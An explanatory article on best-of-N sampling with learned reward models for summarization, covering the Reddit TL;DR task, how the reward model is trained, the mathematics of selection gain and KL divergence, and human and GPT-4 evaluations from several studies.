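# Best-of-N sampling with learned preferences in summarization

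## What is best-of-N sampling?

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better text out of a language model without retraining it. The model writes N outputs for the same input, a second program called the selector scores them, and the reader sees only the one with the highest score. In summarization, the input is a document and the outputs are candidate summaries. The selector is usually a reward model, which has learned to score new summaries by training on people's choices between pairs of summaries.

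In the OpenAI project *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. The definition has hardly changed since, and *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-$N$* (2026) gives it in the same terms. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query, often use related techniques.

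### Why one post gets many summaries

A language model writes a summary one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program draws one token at random from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Because the draws are random, two runs on the same post soon diverge. If one summary opens with "My" and the other with "Girlfriend", that difference affects every token that follows.

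A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. The model outputs a number called a logit for each possible token, and a larger logit means a more probable token. Sampling at temperature T divides every logit by T before turning the logits into probabilities. If three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at T = 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 0.7, the most likely token rises to 77% and the least likely drops to 4%. At T = 2, the probabilities are much closer together, at 51%, 31% and 19%. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 100%.

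At zero temperature, all N candidates would be the same summary, so best-of-N needs some randomness. Stiennon and colleagues found that very low temperatures worked best for single summaries, but they drew their best-of-N candidates at 0.7. A typical candidate is therefore probably a bit worse than the summary the same model would write at zero, and the selector has to make up that difference before best-of-N improves on that summary. Later experiments use higher temperatures. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) drew 60,000 candidate summaries from one prompt at temperature 1, choosing each token from the 50 most probable.

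The model that writes the candidates is called the base model. In the 2020 work, it was a GPT-3-style network that the researchers had already fine-tuned to imitate human-written summaries. The main experiments used versions with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters.

### The TL;DR task

Reddit users who write at length often add a short summary labeled "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". In *TL;DR*, Völske, Potthast and colleagues (2017) collected these posts and their summaries into a dataset. The posts date from 2006 to 2016, according to Webis (2017), the group that distributes the data. The description on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, lists 3,848,330 posts, with an average of 270 words per post and 28 per summary.

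Stiennon and colleagues filtered this dataset by removing duplicates, keeping only forums that a general reader could follow, and dropping posts longer than 512 tokens. They then kept only posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, which left 123,169 posts. About two thirds of these are about relationships, so the range of topics is rather narrow. They restricted summary length because a longer summary can cover more of the post, which means that length partly decides a comparison between a short summary and a long one.

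The task was to write a summary of fewer than 48 tokens that conveys the post as faithfully as possible to someone who will read only the summary. They did not use the more common test bed, news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, because copying an article's first three sentences works too well there. Their labelers (the people they hired to judge summaries) gave those sentences an average of 6.23 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.54 for the human-written reference summaries.

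Researchers at the time usually measured summaries with ROUGE, a family of scores that Lin (2004) introduced in *ROUGE*. ROUGE counts the words, word sequences and word pairs that a summary shares with summaries written by people. It is quick to compute and repeatable, but it can score a false summary above a correct one. Suppose the reference is "My sister lied to my boss". The summary "My boss lied to my sister" contains exactly the same words, and four of its five pairs of neighboring words match, but it reverses who lied to whom. "A family member told my manager something untrue" is correct but shares only one word with the reference.

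The reference summary can also be poor. Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 news articles for which labelers had strongly preferred the article's opening sentences to the reference. In 13 cases the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it included information missing from the article. On Reddit posts, ROUGE matched labelers' preferences about 57% of the time when both summaries came from models trained to imitate human summaries. For summaries from a model trained with human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

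Summarizers are usually trained to reproduce human-written text. This method has a similar problem, because it does not distinguish between inventing a fact and picking the wrong synonym.

### From people's choices to a score

The alternative is to ask people to choose the best of several texts, which is easier than grading each one. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), the forerunner of the 2020 project, found that people struggle to give consistent, fine-grained numerical grades.

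In the 2020 project, each labeler first read two summaries without seeing the post and wrote down what they seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story would miss. The labeler then compared the summaries and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. The instructions listed essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style as criteria, with more weight on the earlier ones but no fixed rule for trading one against another.

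Labelers' choices between summaries are noisy. On pairs of summaries from a single 1.3-billion-parameter model, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The researchers published one pair to show that accuracy and coverage can favor different summaries. The original post is by a woman anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. The first summary describes her as unsure whether to try on dresses at all, which she never quite says. The second is accurate but mentions only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four labelers chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one. A reward model trained on such choices learns to predict them, including the labelers' mistakes.

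Researchers still use the comparisons. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reanalyzed about 177,000 of them. The summaries came from 81 sources, including human writers and many versions of the models.

Comparisons are also used to measure success, usually through the win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which people prefer one method's output to another's. Ties usually count as half a win, so a method that wins 55 of 100 comparisons, ties 10 and loses 35 has a win rate of 60%. A win rate of 50% means that the two methods did equally well. The win rate depends on what the method is compared with, which in the TL;DR experiments is usually the summary that the post's author wrote. It does not show how much better the preferred outputs were.

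To build a reward model, Stiennon and colleagues took a copy of the fine-tuned summarizer and added a final layer that outputs a single number. Call that number $r(x, y)$, the score of summary $y$ for post $x$. Training adjusts the network to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over all the comparisons:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

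The innermost part is the preferred summary's score minus the other summary's score. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ converts this difference into the predicted probability that a person would make the same choice as the labeler. The negative logarithm makes the loss small when this probability is high. If the two summaries score the same, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred summary is ahead by 2 points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is only 0.13. If it is behind by 2 points, the loss is 2.13. Confident mistakes produce large losses, so training pushes the scores apart in the direction of the human choice.

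This way of linking scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since the 1950s. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons can determine only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to the score of every summary of a post doesn't change the loss, so a score of 2.1 means little by itself. This doesn't affect best-of-N, because it uses only the order of candidates for the same post.

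### The algorithm

1. Give the document to the base model and sample N candidates independently.
2. Score each candidate with the selector.
3. Find the candidate with the highest score.
4. Return that candidate and discard the others.

In symbols, the method draws $y_1, \dots, y_N$ from the base model and returns the $y_i$ with the largest $r(x, y_i)$. With N = 1 this is ordinary sampling. A judge (a general language model prompted to grade) or a crude rule such as "take the longest" could replace the reward model in step 2.

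Here is an invented example with N = 4. The post reads: "My roommate moved out in March and still owes me 400 dollars for electricity. I've texted her twice and she says she'll pay once she starts her new job. I really don't want to go to small claims court, because we have all the same friends. How do I bring it up again without a fight?"

| Candidate | Score |
|---|---|
| A. My roommate moved out and owes me money. What should I do? | 0.4 |
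| B. Former roommate owes me 400 dollars for electricity and keeps putting it off. How do I ask again without a fight? | 1.7 |
| C. Former roommate owes me 400 dollars for electricity and refuses to pay. I'm taking her to small claims court, but we share friends. How do I avoid a fight? | 2.1 |
| D. I texted my roommate twice about her new job. | −0.9 |

Best-of-4 returns C, which is wrong because the roommate has not refused to pay and the writer wants to stay out of court. C may have scored well because it is specific, mentions the friends and the court, and is the longest of the four. In its account of the 2020 project, OpenAI notes that labelers tended to prefer longer summaries. The 0.4 gap between C and B corresponds to only a 60% predicted chance that a person would choose C, but the algorithm selects the highest score however small the gap. If sampling had stopped after A and B, the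 reader would have received B, the better summary, so drawing more candidates made the result worse in this case.

No part of best-of-N sampling was new in 2020. Search engines already ranked results with models fitted to users' ratings or clicks, and Stiennon and colleagues took their approach to reward modeling from that work, known as learning to rank. Their main interest was reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the summarizer's weights to make it write higher-scoring summaries. They describe best-of-N as "a simple alternative to reinforcement learning", and the method needs no further training once the reward model exists.

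Best-of-N sampling doesn't change the base model's weights, but it changes how often each summary is returned, and KL divergence measures the size of that change. If the base model writes a summary once in 100 attempts and best-of-8 returns it 5 times in 100, selection has made that summary five times as likely, and the natural logarithm of 5 is about 1.6. The KL divergence is the average of such logarithms over the summaries that best-of-N returns. It is zero if best-of-N returns every summary as often as the base model would, and it grows as best-of-N favors summaries that the base model rarely writes. Stiennon and colleagues put it at 1.2 for best-of-8 and 5.2 for best-of-512. Unlike best-of-N sampling, reinforcement learning has no built-in limit on KL divergence, so both OpenAI projects subtracted a penalty for it from the reward to keep the trained model close to where it started.

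### What people use it for

The simplest use of best-of-N sampling is to choose which output to show a reader. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, classifies this as inference-time scaling, which means using more computation to produce an answer without changing the model's weights.

The same procedure can also choose training data. Lambert calls this "rejection sampling": sample many outputs for many prompts, score them, and fine-tune the model on the best. Stiennon and colleagues use that name for plain best-of-N too, so its meaning varies between papers. With many prompts, "best" can mean more than one thing. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four outputs each, taking the top output for each prompt gives one training example per prompt. Taking the five highest scores overall gives two examples from the third prompt and none from the fifth. This second rule compares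 scores across prompts, which a loss based on score differences within a prompt does not constrain.

Other researchers sample several outputs, label some as preferred and others as rejected, and train a new reward model on the pairs. *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) describes sampling from a single model in this way as the most common method of constructing preference data, and examines what reward function a model learns from such pairs. Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF) also uses selection to make training data, fine-tuning a model on selected revisions of its summaries.

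Finally, best-of-N can test a selector. If a score tracks quality, the outputs that maximize it should be good. Stiennon and colleagues ran this test on ROUGE and three of their reward models, with N as high as 2,048, and had people judge the selected outputs. Only the order of the scores matters, so metrics on different scales can be compared directly. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) uses newly trained reward models to select from 8 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, then scores the selections with two other reward models instead of human judges. This costs far less than human evaluation, but any errors the scoring models share with the models being tested can skew the results.

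## How much can choosing among N summaries gain?

Differences in quality among the N summaries limit how much selection can gain, and a selector that makes mistakes achieves only part of that gain. The simplest case is a perfect selector, which always returns the summary with the highest true quality.

### With a perfect selector

A program draws N summaries of a post, keeps the best, and then draws one more. Because all N + 1 summaries come from the same model, each is equally likely to be the best. The extra summary is the best with probability 1/(N+1). Otherwise the kept summary is the best, so its win rate against a fresh sample is N/(N+1).

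The best of N summaries beats a fresh sample from the same model with probability N/(N+1), whatever the distribution of quality, as long as there are no ties. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that N/(N+1) is an upper limit when ties can happen. Suppose half of a model's summaries are equally good and the other half are equally bad. The best of many is almost certainly good, but half of the fresh samples are also good and tie with it. If a tie counts as half a win, the win rate never exceeds 75%, however large N gets.

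The same argument applies to a bad selector if its scores also decide the comparison. The candidate that a reward model scores highest out of 64 beats a fresh sample 98.5% of the time by that model's scores, even if the scores are random numbers. So a win rate measured this way is not evidence of quality. The win rate is lower with human judges, partly because the selector makes mistakes and partly because people disagree with one another.

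The gain from choosing the best of N summaries depends on how their quality is distributed, and the usual assumption is a normal distribution. The gain is then the expected maximum of N normal draws, measured in standard deviations above the average candidate. For N = 2, the two draws differ by 2/√π standard deviations on average, and the better one is half of that above the mean, or 0.56. There is no such simple formula for general N, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a page on gwern.net, gives values from numerical integration. The table shows them beside a common approximation, √(2 ln N).

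| N | Win rate against a fresh sample | Expected gain (standard deviations) | √(2 ln N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 80% | 1.03 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 83% | 1.16 | 1.79 |
| 16 | 94% | 1.77 | 2.35 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 2.34 | 2.88 |

The approximation comes from the tail of the normal distribution, where the share of draws more than t standard deviations above the mean shrinks roughly like $e^{-t^2/2}$. The best of N draws tends to be near the point that only about one draw in N exceeds. Setting $e^{-t^2/2} = 1/N$ and solving for t gives √(2 ln N). This ignores some factors that make the true share smaller, so the result is too high, and far too high for small N. But it explains why the returns diminish. Going from 4 candidates to 16 takes 12 more summaries and adds 0.74 standard deviations, while going from 16 to 64 takes 48 more and adds 0.58.

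### With an imperfect selector

In practice, a selector has only a score to estimate quality. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between score and true quality among candidates for the same post. We restrict ρ to a single post because a score could track quality well across posts, by being higher for posts that are easy to summarize, and still be useless for choosing between two summaries of one post.

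Put both quantities on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If they are jointly normal, then

$$\text{quality} = \rho \times \text{score} + \sqrt{1-\rho^2} \times \text{noise},$$

where the noise has mean 0 and is independent of the score. Best-of-N picks the highest score, whose expected value is the one in the table. The pick reveals nothing about the noise, which averages out to zero. The expected quality of the winner is therefore ρ times the perfect selector's gain. *Sampling headroom is not selection gain* (2026), a paper about choosing among the outputs of video models, calls this the "verifier-quality law" and points out that the ratio is ρ for every pool of more than one candidate.

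With 64 candidates and ρ = 0.5, the gain is 0.5 × 2.34 = 1.17 standard deviations. A perfect selector would gain almost as much, 1.16, from 5 candidates, so the other 59 only make up for the imperfect selector's mistakes. In this model, the chosen summary is truly better than a fresh one about 81% of the time, compared with 98.5% when judged by the selector's own scores.

A selector with ρ = 0.5 picks the better of two candidates two times in three, but it usually misses the best of a large set. With 64 candidates, a selector needs a correlation of about 0.90 for an even chance of finding the best, according to simulations in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. A weaker selector can still gain a lot, because summaries with high scores tend to be better.

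The number of candidates a weak selector needs rises steeply with the target. To match a perfect best-of-64, a selector with ρ = 0.5 needs an expected maximum score of 4.69. That takes roughly 400,000 candidates, according to an approximation by Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024) in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) uses the square-root approximation to derive a general rule that an imperfect selector needs $N^{1/\rho^2}$ candidates to match a perfect selector with N, which is $N^4$ at ρ = 0.5. This rule is only a rough guide to the growth at large N. For N = 5, it gives 625 candidates, ten times the true answer.

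Improving the selector can help more than drawing extra samples. With 64 candidates and a correlation of ρ = 0.5 between the selector's scores and summary quality, doubling the number of candidates raises the expected quality of the chosen summary by about 0.12 standard deviations, while increasing ρ to 0.6 raises it by 0.23. Measured correlations for real judges vary widely.

### What the normal model leaves out

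The quality of a 48-token summary has an upper limit, unlike a normal distribution. If the base model often writes summaries near that limit, the gains run out sooner than in the table. The distribution may also be skewed. If the model usually writes adequate summaries but occasionally writes disastrous ones, most of the gain comes from avoiding the disasters, which takes only a few candidates.

Scores can also tie. When a judge grades in whole numbers, many candidates get the same grade, and the choice among them is arbitrary. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared the formula with a real judge. Based on the judge's correlation with quality, the formula predicted that its picks would achieve 27% of a perfect selector's gain, but they achieved 21%. The paper attributes the shortfall to ties, which affected 67% of cases, and to non-normal tails.

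I think the most serious omission is that ρ describes the average candidate, while best-of-N returns an extreme one.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that at N = 64, nearly half of all winners come from the top 1% of the selector's ranking. A selector that is reliable over most of its range can still be wrong in that top 1%. In a synthetic test in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, a selector with a correlation of about 0.50 achieved only 32% of the perfect selector's gain at N = 4,096, because its errors had a pattern that selection could exploit.

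The gain also depends on how the scoring errors are distributed. Gui and colleagues analyze scores that equal true quality plus an independent error, with quality limited to a fixed range. If the errors are normal, the winner's quality keeps improving as N grows. If large errors are somewhat more common, as in a Laplace distribution, the gain levels off. If they are much more common, an extreme score mostly reflects an extreme error, and the winner's quality eventually falls back toward the average.

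### How far selection moves the model

The KL divergence between best-of-N and the base model follows from a similar argument about ranks. A summary's rank is the share of the base model's summaries that score below it. Ranks of samples from the base model are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The winner's rank is below u only if all N candidates rank below u, which has probability $u^N$. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's rank, $N u^{N-1}$, whose mean is N/(N+1), the win rate from before.

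A single sample's rank has density 1 everywhere, so $N u^{N-1}$ is also the factor by which best-of-N changes how often a summary of rank $u$ appears. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves this for general output spaces. With N = 8, a summary at the top becomes 8 times as frequent, and one in the middle becomes one-sixteenth as frequent. Only summaries in about the top quarter become more frequent.

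The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the summaries that best-of-N returns:

$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \ln\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\,du = \ln N + (N-1)\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \ln u \,du$$

Substituting $v = u^N$ turns the integral on the right into $\frac{1}{N}\int_0^1 \ln v\,dv$, which equals −1/N. The result is

$$\text{KL} = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

For N = 8 this is 2.08 − 0.88 = 1.20 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. It is 3.17 nats for N = 64 and 5.24 nats for N = 512. The first and last values match the 1.2 and 5.2 that Stiennon and colleagues reported.

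OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives an intuition for the formula. If a program sampled until it got a summary from the top 1/N of the distribution, the KL divergence would be exactly ln N. Best-of-N does roughly this but sometimes returns a summary from lower down, so its divergence is smaller by up to one nat. Because the divergence grows logarithmically, reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples. The gain from a normal selector grows with the square root of ln N, and so roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

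Researchers treated this formula as exact for years, but Beirami and colleagues showed that in general it is only an upper bound. The derivation assumes that every summary has its own rank and a negligible probability. If the model writes the same text several times, choosing between the copies changes nothing, yet the formula counts it as a change. In the example with equally likely good and bad outputs, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.17 nats at N = 64 and keeps growing with N.

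*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound differently. It computes the KL divergence for a continuous random variable, where the formula is exact, and then converts that variable into outputs. At most, this conversion merges values, which never increases the KL divergence.

The size of the gap depends on how often candidates repeat. If no output has a probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues prove that the gap is at most 2N(N−1)δ. For 64 candidates and a δ of one in a million, that is a negligible 0.008 nats. The gap becomes large once N is much greater than one divided by the probability of the best output. In their tests with the model Gemma 9B, the formula was already loose at around N = 20 for prompts with few plausible answers, such as "What is the capital of France?" Most summaries are long enough to avoid this,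 though sampling summaries of a short post at low temperature could produce many repeats. Published graphs that use the formula overstate how far best-of-N moved from the base model, so they make the method look less efficient than it is.

### Why only the order of the scores counts

The factor $N u^{N-1}$ depends on the score only through its rank, so applying an increasing function to every score, such as adding a constant, does not change which summary is chosen.

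Gui and colleagues use this to write the value of best-of-N in one line. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of summaries that the selector places at rank u. The expected quality of the winner is then

$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du.$$

If Q rises all the way to the top rank, more candidates never hurt. The benefit of adding a candidate to N depends mostly on how Q changes near rank 1 − 1/N, which is the selector's 90th percentile for 10 candidates and its 99th for 100.

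Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object to measuring a selector's errors by squared error, the average squared difference between score and true quality, because multiplying the scores by ten changes it greatly without changing which outputs are picked. They instead measure how often ranking two typical outputs by score gives a different order from ranking them by true quality.

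Ranks also have practical uses. Raw scores aren't comparable across prompts, so *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-$N$* converts them to ranks in order to use the same stopping rule for every prompt. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the value of best-of-N for models whose commercial interface returns text but no probabilities. Its method needs only enough samples to estimate each output's rank.

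### When the candidates are too similar

The gains above are in standard deviations of quality among candidates for one post. If the candidates are nearly identical, the standard deviation is tiny and so is the gain. Choosing among sixteen candidates that are just four texts, each repeated four times, gains no more than choosing among those four texts. Different wording doesn't help either if the summaries are all equally good.

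Similarity among the candidates also makes the selector less accurate. Suppose its score is true quality plus an error of a fixed typical size. When the candidates are close in quality, the error decides more of the choices, and ρ falls. For example, let quality vary by 1 point on a seven-point scale and the selector's error by 1.73 points, which makes ρ = 0.5. Best-of-16 then gains 0.88 points. Halving the variation in quality to half a point lowers ρ to 0.28 and cuts the gain by more than two thirds, to 0.25 points.

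A higher temperature gives more varied candidates but can lower their average quality. Suppose that candidates sampled at temperature 0.7 average 0.3 standard deviations below the model's single summary at temperature zero. With ρ = 0.5, best-of-2 gains 0.28 standard deviations, which doesn't quite recover the loss, while best-of-4 gains 0.51, which more than recovers it.

### When no good summary turns up

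Selection can only return a summary that the model wrote. If each candidate is good with probability p, the chance that at least one of N is good is $1-(1-p)^N$, which *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) calls coverage. With p = 10%, 16 candidates give 81% coverage. With 64 candidates, coverage is 47% at p = 1% and only 6% at p = 0.1%. Reaching 95% coverage takes about 3/p samples, and the selector still has to pick a good one.

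The density of the winner's rank gives the same limit. It is never greater than N, so best-of-N can make a summary at most N times as frequent as it is in the base model's output. If the base model writes a good summary once in 10,000 attempts, best-of-64 returns one at most 64 times in 10,000, even with a perfect selector. Sriraman and Block make the general point that N must be very large when the base model rarely produces high-quality outputs.

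Average coverage can hide posts where more sampling barely helps. In the roommate example, the base model might misread "she'll pay once she starts her new job" as a refusal nearly every time, so more samples would mostly repeat the mistake. A second model can help if it fails on different posts. Suppose one model writes a good summary 20% of the time on half of the posts and never on the rest, and a second model does the same with the halves swapped. Sixteen candidates from either model alone give 49% coverage across all posts, while eight from each give 83%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves, under a particular statistical model of how the two success rates are related, that the gain from an even mix never increases as those rates become more correlated.

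## Do people prefer the chosen summaries?

In the 2020 TL;DR experiments, people preferred summaries chosen by a reward model to those chosen by ROUGE, and best-of-N matched reinforcement learning when both reached the same score. Newer human tests are few and small, and show modest gains. Other papers replace human readers with a language model or a count of shared words, and either can favor a method for reasons that have little to do with what readers want.

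### The 2020 experiment

Stiennon and colleagues sampled up to 2,048 candidate summaries per post from the fine-tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model and tested four ways of selecting among them: ROUGE, the final reward models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model trained on about three quarters as much data. Labelers then compared the selected summaries with those written by the posts' own authors.

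ROUGE's results peaked at a smaller N than those of any reward model, and the peak was substantially lower. Past the peak, its picks seemed to get worse much faster. All four selectors chose from the same model's output, so the difference comes from the selectors.

Selecting by ROUGE did worse even though it used the post author's own summary as the reference, which no selector would have for a new post. Relying on the reference also limits how well ROUGE can do, because the closer a candidate is to the reference, the closer their comparison is to a tie, and a perfect copy would have a win rate of 50%. A reward model doesn't have this limit because it can score a candidate above the reference.

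The labelers who judged the chosen summaries came from the same pool whose choices had trained the reward models. The experiment therefore shows that the reward models had learned this group's taste under these instructions. Readers with other priorities might agree less with the models' choices. To check whether the group's taste shifted as new labelers joined and existing ones gained practice, the researchers included some comparisons between the fine-tuned model's summaries and the references in most batches. The fine-tuned model's win rate stayed about constant.

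### Best-of-N against reinforcement learning

The project's main method was a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization). The average score rises with a larger N in best-of-N and with a weaker penalty on KL divergence in PPO. Stiennon and colleagues report that labelers found the two methods' summaries similar in quality at the same average score, but they give no figures for this comparison. They also report that the PPO model was farther from the base model in KL divergence.

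The paper's list of training data gives an idea of how much farther PPO moved from the base model. Labelers compared best-of-8, at 1.2 nats from the base model, with a PPO model at 3.8 nats; best-of-64, at 3.2 nats, with one at 9.4; and best-of-512, at 5.2 nats, with one at 19.0. All six used the same reward model and started from the same fine-tuned summarizer. The paper does not explain the pairings, but they look like an attempt to match the two methods at similar strength. If so, PPO moved roughly three times as far for a similar result.

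A likely reason is that best-of-N changes how often a summary appears based only on its score. PPO changes the model's weights, which can also alter wording in ways that increase the KL divergence without affecting the reward model's score.

The same numbers show that KL divergence is a poor way to compare quality across the two methods. The final 1.3-billion-parameter PPO model had a KL divergence of 18 nats from its starting point. By the formula in the previous section, best-of-N would need about 180 million candidates to reach that divergence, but it may produce equally good summaries at a much lower one.

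Labelers preferred a PPO model's summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time. For a model ten times its size, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. These results are for PPO, not best-of-N, but they show how much people valued summaries optimized for a reward model learned from human preferences. Part of PPO's advantage came from its longer summaries, which explained about a third of the gap between PPO and imitation at 6.7 billion parameters. Length could also account for some of the preference for best-of-N summaries, since the reward models that selected them also gave higher scores to longer summaries.

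### When GPT-4 is the reader

Later researchers used best-of-N on TL;DR mainly as a baseline. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains a summarizer directly on pairs of preferred and rejected summaries, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The paper compared DPO with PPO and best-of-N, using the preference data that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. The base model was a fine-tuned version of GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, and N was 1, 4, 16, 64 or 128.

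GPT-4 judged each method's summaries against human-written references. At temperature zero, DPO won 61% of the time and PPO won 57%. DPO's best win rate was also higher than best-of-N's, although the paper describes best-of-N as a strong baseline. The gains from adding candidates leveled off at around 64 to 128. Slow growth is hard to distinguish from no growth at that point, because doubling 64 candidates adds little even in the normal model.

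To check GPT-4's judgments, Rafailov and colleagues also asked people to judge three sets of summaries, each against PPO at temperature zero. They tried two prompts for GPT-4, one asking which summary better covers the important points and the other also asking for concision. The table shows the share of comparisons that each set won.

| Summaries compared with PPO | People | GPT-4, simple prompt | GPT-4, concise prompt |
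|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 58% | 47% | 54% |
| Fine-tuned base model, temperature 0.25 | 43% | 27% | 32% |
| PPO, temperature 1 | 17% | 13% | 12% |

Whether DPO or PPO wins depends on the prompt used to have GPT-4 compare the summaries. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, and DPO lost to PPO. Rafailov and colleagues used the concise prompt for their main results because it brought GPT-4's choices closer to people's.

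Even with that prompt, GPT-4 rated the fine-tuned base model 11 points lower than people did. Best-of-N picks all its summaries from that model's outputs, so if GPT-4 underrates something in the model's style, it probably underrates the picks too, and best-of-N would look weaker against DPO than it would to human readers. This is untested because the human study did not include best-of-N. On individual comparisons between DPO and PPO, GPT-4 agreed with people 67% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another (65%), but that level of agreement does not rule out a bias for or against a whole method.

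The ILF experiments also applied best-of-64 to TL;DR posts, and they belong with written feedback in a later section.

### Choosing summaries of political opinion

A newer test uses a harder kind of summary and a general language model as the judge. Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, gave a model left-leaning and right-leaning articles on one topic and asked it to summarize one side in a single sentence. A good summary has high coverage, the share of that side's key points it includes, and high faithfulness, the share of the summary's key points that come from that side.

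Ri and colleagues built a test for selectors before using any. Five graduate students highlighted the main arguments in 50 sets of articles, and a language model rewrote each highlight as a short key point. The researchers then produced 370 summaries from known mixtures of true and false key points. They took the false ones from the opposing side or reversed true ones.

One example in the paper concerns the Florida governor Ron DeSantis. The paper lists three key points: that he has authoritarian tendencies, that his proposed election police threaten democracy, and that his restrictions contradict his claim to lead the freest state. The low-quality summary includes the first and third. It reverses the second by saying the article praises the election police, and it adds advice to Trump from the other side. Measured against the listed key points, its coverage is two thirds and its faithfulness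 is one half.

The selector was Qwen2.5-14B, prompted to grade coverage and faithfulness from 1 to 5. Its coverage grades had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the true values and identified the better of two summaries of the same articles 75% of the time. For faithfulness, the correlation was 0.62, but the grades identified the better summary only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Ties between whole-number grades may explain part of this. The pairwise results are more relevant than the correlations because best-of-N only compares summaries of the same input.

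Llama-3.1-8B wrote nine candidates for each input, and the selector picked one. The main alternatives were a single summary, three rounds of self-refinement (in which the model criticizes and revises its own text), and a debate among three copies of the model. Ri and colleagues also used the selector's grades to make training pairs for DPO, treating higher-scoring candidates as preferred. Political science students marked the key points in the articles and summaries and matched them, giving about 75 annotated summaries per method. The table shows the average number of key points per summary.

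| Method | Included | Missed | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single summary | 1.34 | 3.06 | 0.77 |
| Self-refinement | 1.41 | 2.91 | 0.79 |
| Debate | 1.37 | 2.97 | 0.74 |
| Best of 9 | 1.54 | 2.88 | 0.74 |
| DPO on ranked candidates | 1.72 | 2.50 | 0.62 |

Summaries chosen by best-of-9 had on average 0.21 more key points than single summaries, and almost the same number of unsupported points. This is consistent with a selector that can recognize coverage but not faithfulness. The gain could be luck, because the counts vary a lot between summaries and the standard error of the difference is about 0.15 if the two sets are independent. The DPO model's gain of 0.38 is less likely to be luck. Length does not explain the best-of-9 result, since the chosen summaries were about 9% shorter than the single ones.

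The students counted content and did not say which summary they liked better. Their counts measure errors more precisely than a preference vote would, but they are only indirect evidence of whether readers prefer the chosen summaries, because a reader might care more about one invented claim than about two missing points.

Ri and colleagues also ran automatic evaluations, where best-of-9 beat every method except the DPO model by a considerable margin. They scored coverage by giving the selector's own prompt to a different model, Mistral-7B. Changing the model removes some shared errors, but a prompt that rewards the wrong thing will skew both the selector and the evaluation the same way. Their faithfulness score, AlignScore, is better evidence because it comes from a separately trained fact-checking model. In their pairwise test, AlignScore identified the more faithful summary 77% of the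 time.

The shared prompt also affects a comparison between selectors. When Ri and colleagues replaced the language-model grades with ROUGE, the picks scored worse on the automatic measures. Some of the difference in coverage scores would be likely even if the two sets of picks were equally good, because only the language-model selector followed the same instructions as the evaluation. In the test with known key points, a recall version of ROUGE picked the summary with more coverage in 78% of pairs, slightly more often than Qwen did.

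### News summaries and agreement among candidates

Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, asked news readers whether they preferred the chosen summaries. Their selector, ConSUM, chooses among 16 candidates without a reward model trained on preferences. Three quarters of its score is consensus, or how well a candidate agrees with 64 other summaries from the same model. The other quarter is consistency with the article, measured with one of two existing fact-checking metrics, FENICE or FIZZ.

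The idea behind consensus is that a model's invented details tend to vary between samples, while facts from the article recur. A candidate that contradicts most of the others is therefore suspect. A metric called MENLI measures agreement by testing whether one text implies or contradicts another.

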